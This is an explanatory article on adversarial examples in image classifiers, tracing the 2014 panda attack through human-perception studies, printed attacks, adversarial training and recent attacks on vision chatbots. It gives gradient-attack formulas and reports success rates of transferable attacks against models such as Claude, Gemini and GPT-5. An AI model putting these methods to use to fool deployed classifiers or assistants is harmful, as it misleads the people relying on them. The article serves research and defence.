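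The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers these results together with Zhou and Firestone's. It concludes that the features behind networks' sensitivity are useful for prediction and not just the product of overfitting. This is reasonable for the standard attacks Ilyas and colleagues used, but Nakkiran's examples show that it doesn't apply to every adversarial example. The argument over causes continued with a 2025 paper by Gorton and Lewis, who adapted the 2019 title by replacing "features" with "superposition".

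No one knows whether the static added to the panda contained real clues. It was computed from an ordinary gradient, and standard gradient attacks tend to pick up useful features. But attacks of this kind transfer to other networks only to a limited extent, and in Nakkiran's experiments, attacks that transferred poorly tended to lack useful features. The attack was also untargeted, so it may have weakened the clues to a panda as much as it added clues to a gibbon. MIT Technology Review's account, in which the network found a pattern typical of gibbon photographs, is therefore only one possibility.

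Changes nearly as faint as the panda's can contain enough information to train a classifier. Nakkiran gives the limit on the change to each picture in the original CIFAR-10 experiment as a straight-line distance of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, that is about 2.3 grey levels each.

### Bananas and crocodiles

Whether people are vulnerable to adversarial examples depends partly on the definition. Elsayed and colleagues used Goodfellow's broad one, which allows large changes and brief viewing. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, apply the stricter definition that researchers commonly use for networks. If f(x) is the label a viewer gives to image x, and the viewer gets the original right, an adversarial example is a change δ such that

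$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

for some small ε. What makes networks' weakness so serious, in their view, is that attackers can do this with any picture and any label. Ambiguous drawings and visual illusions don't qualify, because they work only for particular images.

Wichmann and Geirhos altered a photograph of bananas by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a standard network labelled it "African crocodile". They conjecture that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile, but say they "would love to be proven wrong". In a convincing demonstration, a person would see the picture at the centre of their vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

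Wichmann and Geirhos think people often misread the 2018 experiment as proof that humans have adversarial examples. Its participants were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered photographs, and the two choices were always similar things, such as a cat and a dog. They consider this a sensible way to look for small effects, but it doesn't show that a faint pattern can make people see any picture as anything else.

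The 2023 experiments with unlimited viewing come closer to their conditions. A limit of 0.01 is about 2.6 grey levels, so the smallest changes Veerabadran and colleagues tested were within it. Those changes made people slightly more likely to choose one copy over another, but did not lead them to misname either. None of these experiments showed a person mistaking a panda for a gibbon, at the original strength or any other.

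People probably resist these perturbations partly because they rely heavily on shape, which a faint perturbation can hardly alter. Wichmann and Geirhos describe tests with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always answered "cat". Networks trained on ImageNet favoured the texture 57.1% to 82.8% of the time, depending on their design. More recent networks rely more on shape, but the best still fell short of people in a 2021 comparison of 52 networks.

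Elsayed and colleagues suggested another reason, feedback within the brain, because their pictures fooled people at a glance but generally not after a longer look. However, they never varied feedback directly, and a longer look also gives the eyes time to gather more detail. Wichmann and Geirhos add that feedback can't give a network abilities that a network without feedback couldn't have. Engineers can "unroll" a network that uses feedback to process a picture in ten rounds into a longer one with ten successive stages and no feedback that computes the same answer.

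## Running the panda again, from 2016 to today's models

The programmer Julia Evans tried the panda attack again a year after the paper. She announced the results on 24 December 2015 in a blog post, *how to trick a neural network into thinking a panda is a vulture*. The full article, in the Recurse Center's quarterly, Code Words, includes code so that readers can repeat everything.

Evans also attacked GoogLeNet, using a trained copy from the Berkeley vision lab. Before the attack, this copy gave "panda" 99.57% confidence instead of the original 57.7%, so the photograph, the copy of the network or the way the software prepared the image must have been different. In log-odds, "panda" started at about 5.4 instead of 0.3, so the attack had to lower it much further. A single step along the signs of the gradient still made GoogLeNet classify the panda as a weasel.

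The article doesn't give the size of that step, but it gives step sizes for another picture, a completely black square that GoogLeNet had labelled "velvet" with 27% confidence and "paper towel" with 4%. One step of 0.9 raised "paper towel" to 16%. Evans describes the added values as less than 1/256, which fits a scale from 0 to 255, where 0.9 is just under one grey level. The 2014 perturbation was about that size if GoogLeNet's inputs ran from −1 to 1.

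The vulture in the title took more work. Evans chose that label in advance and altered the picture in 100 steps to bring GoogLeNet's classification closer to it. During some of those steps, GoogLeNet classified the picture as an ostrich. According to its abstract, the talk *How to trick a neural network!* would include turning a panda into a vulture live. Evans's results confirm that GoogLeNet is easy to fool with an altered picture of a panda, but they don't reproduce the "gibbon" label or the 99.3% confidence.

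One result puzzled Evans. Adding the sign pattern should have made the picture less like a panda, but it had the opposite effect. The published code suggests why. It calculates the gradient of the panda's share, p, while the 2014 recipe uses the gradient of the error, −ln p. The two are related by

$$\nabla_x(-\ln p)=-\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_x p$$

Because p is positive, the two gradients have opposite signs at every pixel, so Evans had to subtract the pattern, whereas the 2014 team added it.

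### How often one step works

Two years after the panda paper, Goodfellow helped measure how typical its result was. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio ran FGSM on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They tested Inception v3, GoogLeNet's successor, with ε ranging from 2 to 128 grey levels.

Even at two grey levels, FGSM halved the share of photographs that the network classified correctly. The panda's perturbation was less than half as strong and GoogLeNet was an older network, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that the 2014 attack had about an even chance of working, and that a single step on a randomly chosen photograph will fail fairly often.

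FGSM fooled the same type of network on every photograph Carlini and Wagner tried, a much higher success rate than Kurakin and colleagues reported. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Carlini and Wagner searched for an ε that worked on each photograph, while Kurakin and colleagues applied the same ε to all of theirs.

As the step size grew, accuracy stayed roughly the same until ε reached 32, then slowly fell to almost zero at 128, where the perturbation hides the subject from people too. The linear explanation of 2014 does not easily account for this. If the network's response were linear over such distances, a step of 16 grey levels would move the scores eight times as far as a step of two, and far more photographs should be misclassified. The gradient seems to predict the network's response well only close to the original picture.

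An attacker can get around this by recalculating the gradient along the way. Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method moves every pixel value by one grey level, finds the new gradient, moves again, and pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k+\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\big)\big\}$$

The iterative method took 20 steps for an ε of 16. It fooled the network more often than FGSM did as long as ε was below 48, and its perturbations were finer and damaged the picture less.

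### Why a gibbon?

Nobody chose "gibbon" in 2014, and the mathematics shows how little say an attacker has in an attack like this. Let z_j be the network's score for class j and p_j the share that softmax gives it. The gradient of the error on "panda" is then

$$\nabla_x J=\sum_{j\neq\text{panda}}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_{\text{panda}}\big)$$

Each term points in the direction that helps one wrong class overtake the panda, and its weight is the probability the network already assigns to that class. Suppose a network gives a photograph 60% for "panda", 30% for "gibbon" and 10% for "airliner". The gibbon's term then has three times the weight of the airliner's, regardless of which class the attacker would prefer. The most likely wrong answer is therefore the class the network already ranked second. That class doesn't always win, because some scores respond more strongly than others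 to changes in the image, and because FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries.

Many of ImageNet's classes are similar, so the resulting errors are often dull. Kurakin and colleagues mention "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Evans's attempts to turn a photograph of a dog into a tennis ball likewise produced other kinds of dog. Jeff Dean of Google suggested to Evans that the network had been trained on far more dogs than pandas and so was better at recognising them.

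In many cases, the correct label also stays near the top of the network's ranking. In a sample of 102 photographs with an ε of 2, the network ranked the correct label first for 35.3% after the attack and in the top five for 53.9%. The panda image, labeled as a different animal with 99.3% confidence, was a more dramatic failure than most of these.

To get more striking errors, such as a dog labelled an aeroplane, Kurakin and colleagues altered each photograph to push the network towards the class to which it had given the lowest probability, again in many small steps. With an ε of 8, none of the 102 photographs in one sample kept its correct label.

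### The attack on paper

Kurakin and colleagues then printed their pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and cropped the photographs automatically. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive this process. The table gives the share of pictures that the network classified correctly, with each row based on 102 randomly chosen photographs.

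| Method | ε in grey levels | Altered file | Unaltered picture, printed and photographed | Altered picture, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 65.7% | 54.5% |
| FGSM | 4 | 33.3% | 72.5% | 52.9% |
| FGSM | 8 | 30.4% | 70.6% | 49.0% |
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 70.7% | 62.6% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
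| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

Printing and photographing cause some errors even without an attack, so the last two columns have to be read together. At two grey levels, FGSM lowered accuracy on the photographed pictures by only about 11 percentage points, and 61.1% of the attacks that had worked on the file stopped working. At 16 grey levels, it lowered accuracy by about 43 points, and only 12.5% of those attacks stopped working. The panda's perturbation was weaker than any in the table, so the model would probably have classified a photographed printout as a panda again.

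The attack that fooled the network most often on digital files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. It aimed for the least likely class at an ε of 16 and fooled the network on 99% of the files, but the network labeled most of the photographed copies correctly. Kurakin and colleagues think iterative methods such as this one rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy.

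They also ran a test that favoured the attacker more, using only pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, after it. With FGSM at 16 grey levels, the network got 5.1% of the photographed pictures right. Popular Science's figure of "up to 97%" probably comes from a selection like this, which would make it a poor guide to how well the attack works on a random picture.

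For the iterative methods, pictures selected because the network was confidently wrong about them fooled it less often after being photographed than random ones did. With the basic method at 16 grey levels, the network correctly classified 60.0% of the selected pictures after photographing, compared with 49.0% of the random ones. High confidence in a wrong label therefore isn't evidence that an attack will survive being photographed, and this applies to the panda's 99.3% too.

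Digital changes to an image can also undo an attack. In a test on 1,000 photographs with an ε of 16, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of successful FGSM attacks. Blurring, added noise and JPEG compression undid more, including up to 80% or 90% of attacks by the iterative methods.

A faint pattern can still fool a network after being printed and photographed if the attacker designs it for that process. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the 2016 set-up with perturbations of 2 to 16 grey levels, but bases each attack on the network's outputs for photographs of the printouts. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. The same attacks worked poorly on the original files because they were tuned to the printer and camera. The experiment used only six photographs, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how often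 they would succeed.

### Networks trained to resist

The adversarial training of 2014 protected a network against the single step it had trained on. In 2017 Madry and colleagues replaced that step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and stays within the limit ε, much like the basic iterative method. As *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts, they described training as a contest between two optimisations:

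$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the permitted change δ that most increases the network's error on each training image. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that error. Training on the worst change the attacker can find, rather than one found in a single step, makes the network less likely to learn a defence that works only against weak attacks.

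Researchers compare such networks on the RobustBench ranking, which lists their clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images a network gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For ImageNet, the attacks can usually change each pixel value by up to 4/255, or four grey levels. If GoogLeNet's inputs ran from −1 to 1, the limit for the panda was about 0.9/255, and the modern limit is about four and a half times as large.

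| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 2022 | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| Swin-L | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ViT-g | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The first row comes from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), which presented 38.6% as a record. The third is the best of 30 ImageNet networks from RobustBench that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed in July 2026. MeanSparse is a small modification made to a network after adversarial training. The other two rows come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), by Wang, Li and colleagues, who trained the ViT-g network themselves.

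Progress was fast until 2024 but has been hard to find since. Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench still dates from that year. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues chose four of the strongest robust networks for their experiments in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). The best, a Swin-L, had a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images.

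Wang and colleagues got their 71.0% mainly through scale. Their network has about a billion parameters, and they trained it on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To save computation, they used small versions of the pictures and weak attacks for most of the training, then switched to full-size pictures and stronger attacks for a short final stage. Even so, the training took about 12 times as much computation as that of the previous record-holder.

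In their tests on a smaller network, the panda's single-step method worked as well as three-step attacks in the long first stage. Robust accuracy was 52.5% with either, provided that the final stage used three steps. Using one step in the final stage lowered it to 50.6%.

The panda attack's change of 0.9 grey levels is within the limit of four, so if the best-defended network resists every attack at 4/255 on a given photograph, it also resists the panda attack. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs at the panda attack's strength should therefore be between 71.0% and 83.9%. Most of its mistakes would be on photographs that it misclassifies even without an attack.

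The lower figure may be slightly too high, because AutoAttack doesn't always find the most damaging change. In RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-10, a network with MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but other attacks reduced it to 73.10%.

Protected networks are still less accurate on unaltered photographs. Across the 30 ImageNet networks, Bunzel found an average accuracy of 73.12% on unaltered photographs and 46.69% under attack. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs was on average 8.5 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same design. The best ordinary network got 91.0% of unaltered photographs right, 7 points more than Wang and colleagues' network and 12 more than the top entry on RobustBench.

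Ordinary networks like this have no such protection, and high accuracy doesn't provide it, as Carlini and Wagner's attacks on Inception v3 showed. There is little reason to expect that fooling an ordinary classifier today, with access to its parameters, would be harder than it was for the 2014 team.

Adversarial training also gives a little protection against kinds of attack not used in the training. Wang and colleagues trained their network only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. It was still right 70.4% of the time against attacks that limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, and 46.7% of the time against attacks that limit the sum of all the changes. These results are better than one would expect from the 2018 digit network, although all these limits still keep the altered picture close to an original.

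Reznik and colleagues looked for errors without starting from an original photograph, by searching an image generator's output for pictures that one robust network confidently put in one class and a second put in another. They produced 1,008 of these, using eight classes such as lion, golden retriever and race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time and the networks' predictions 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

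The average in that last result had to be 50%, because the two networks disagree about every picture and each person's answer must match exactly one of them. The experiment does show that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A network that resists the panda attack can still sort unfamiliar pictures differently than people do.

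### Pandas shown to chatbots

Chatbots that read images describe a picture in words rather than choosing from 1,000 labels. They usually give no percentages, so researchers have to decide when a description counts as wrong. Outsiders can't see the parameters of commercial chatbots, so they have to rely on pictures that fool other models and happen to fool the chatbots too.

In 2023 Dong and colleagues altered a photograph of a giant panda, and Google's chatbot Bard described it as a woman's face. The attack made Bard misdescribe 22% of their images, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (2023) had already reported that Bard failed on adversarial pictures, but it showed only four groups of pictures and questions.

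*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) includes another altered panda. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 and a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series all described it as a dog. The researchers had picked the dog in advance and used the ordinary browser versions of the chatbots, which made the task harder in both respects than the untargeted, white-box attack of 2014. But like the original panda, this is a chosen example and can't show how often the attack works.

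The best recent source for a success rate is *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), also from October. The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of images on each of five chatbots: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. They altered one image in each pair to make the chatbot mistake it for the other. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average.

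The attacks have changed along with the models, so the figures of 22% and 66.7% don't show that chatbots have become three times as easy to fool. On one version of GPT-5.6, the better of two earlier methods succeeded on 25.0% of the same image pairs and the new one on 55.7%. A low rate can therefore mean that the attack was weak, which may partly explain Bard's 22%.

Some evidence suggests that newer models are harder to fool when the attack stays the same. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both a picture and a text, then asked small OpenAI models whether the two had the same content. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small versions of GPT-4.1, but 33% and 47% on two small versions of GPT-5. Since the text was altered too, the errors aren't purely visual, and the test is weak evidence of how the models would describe a panda.

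Small models that anyone can download vary even more. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attackers again chose the wrong answer in advance. They succeeded more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision with the larger perturbations, but about 2% against Phi-3.5-Vision at every strength tested. In one example, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance after a change with an ε of 0.05. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about 13 grey levels, far more than the change to the panda. The paper still calls the original and altered pictures visually indistinguishable.

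Engineers can also use adversarial training on these models. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies it both when a model learns to match pictures with text and when it later learns to follow instructions about pictures.
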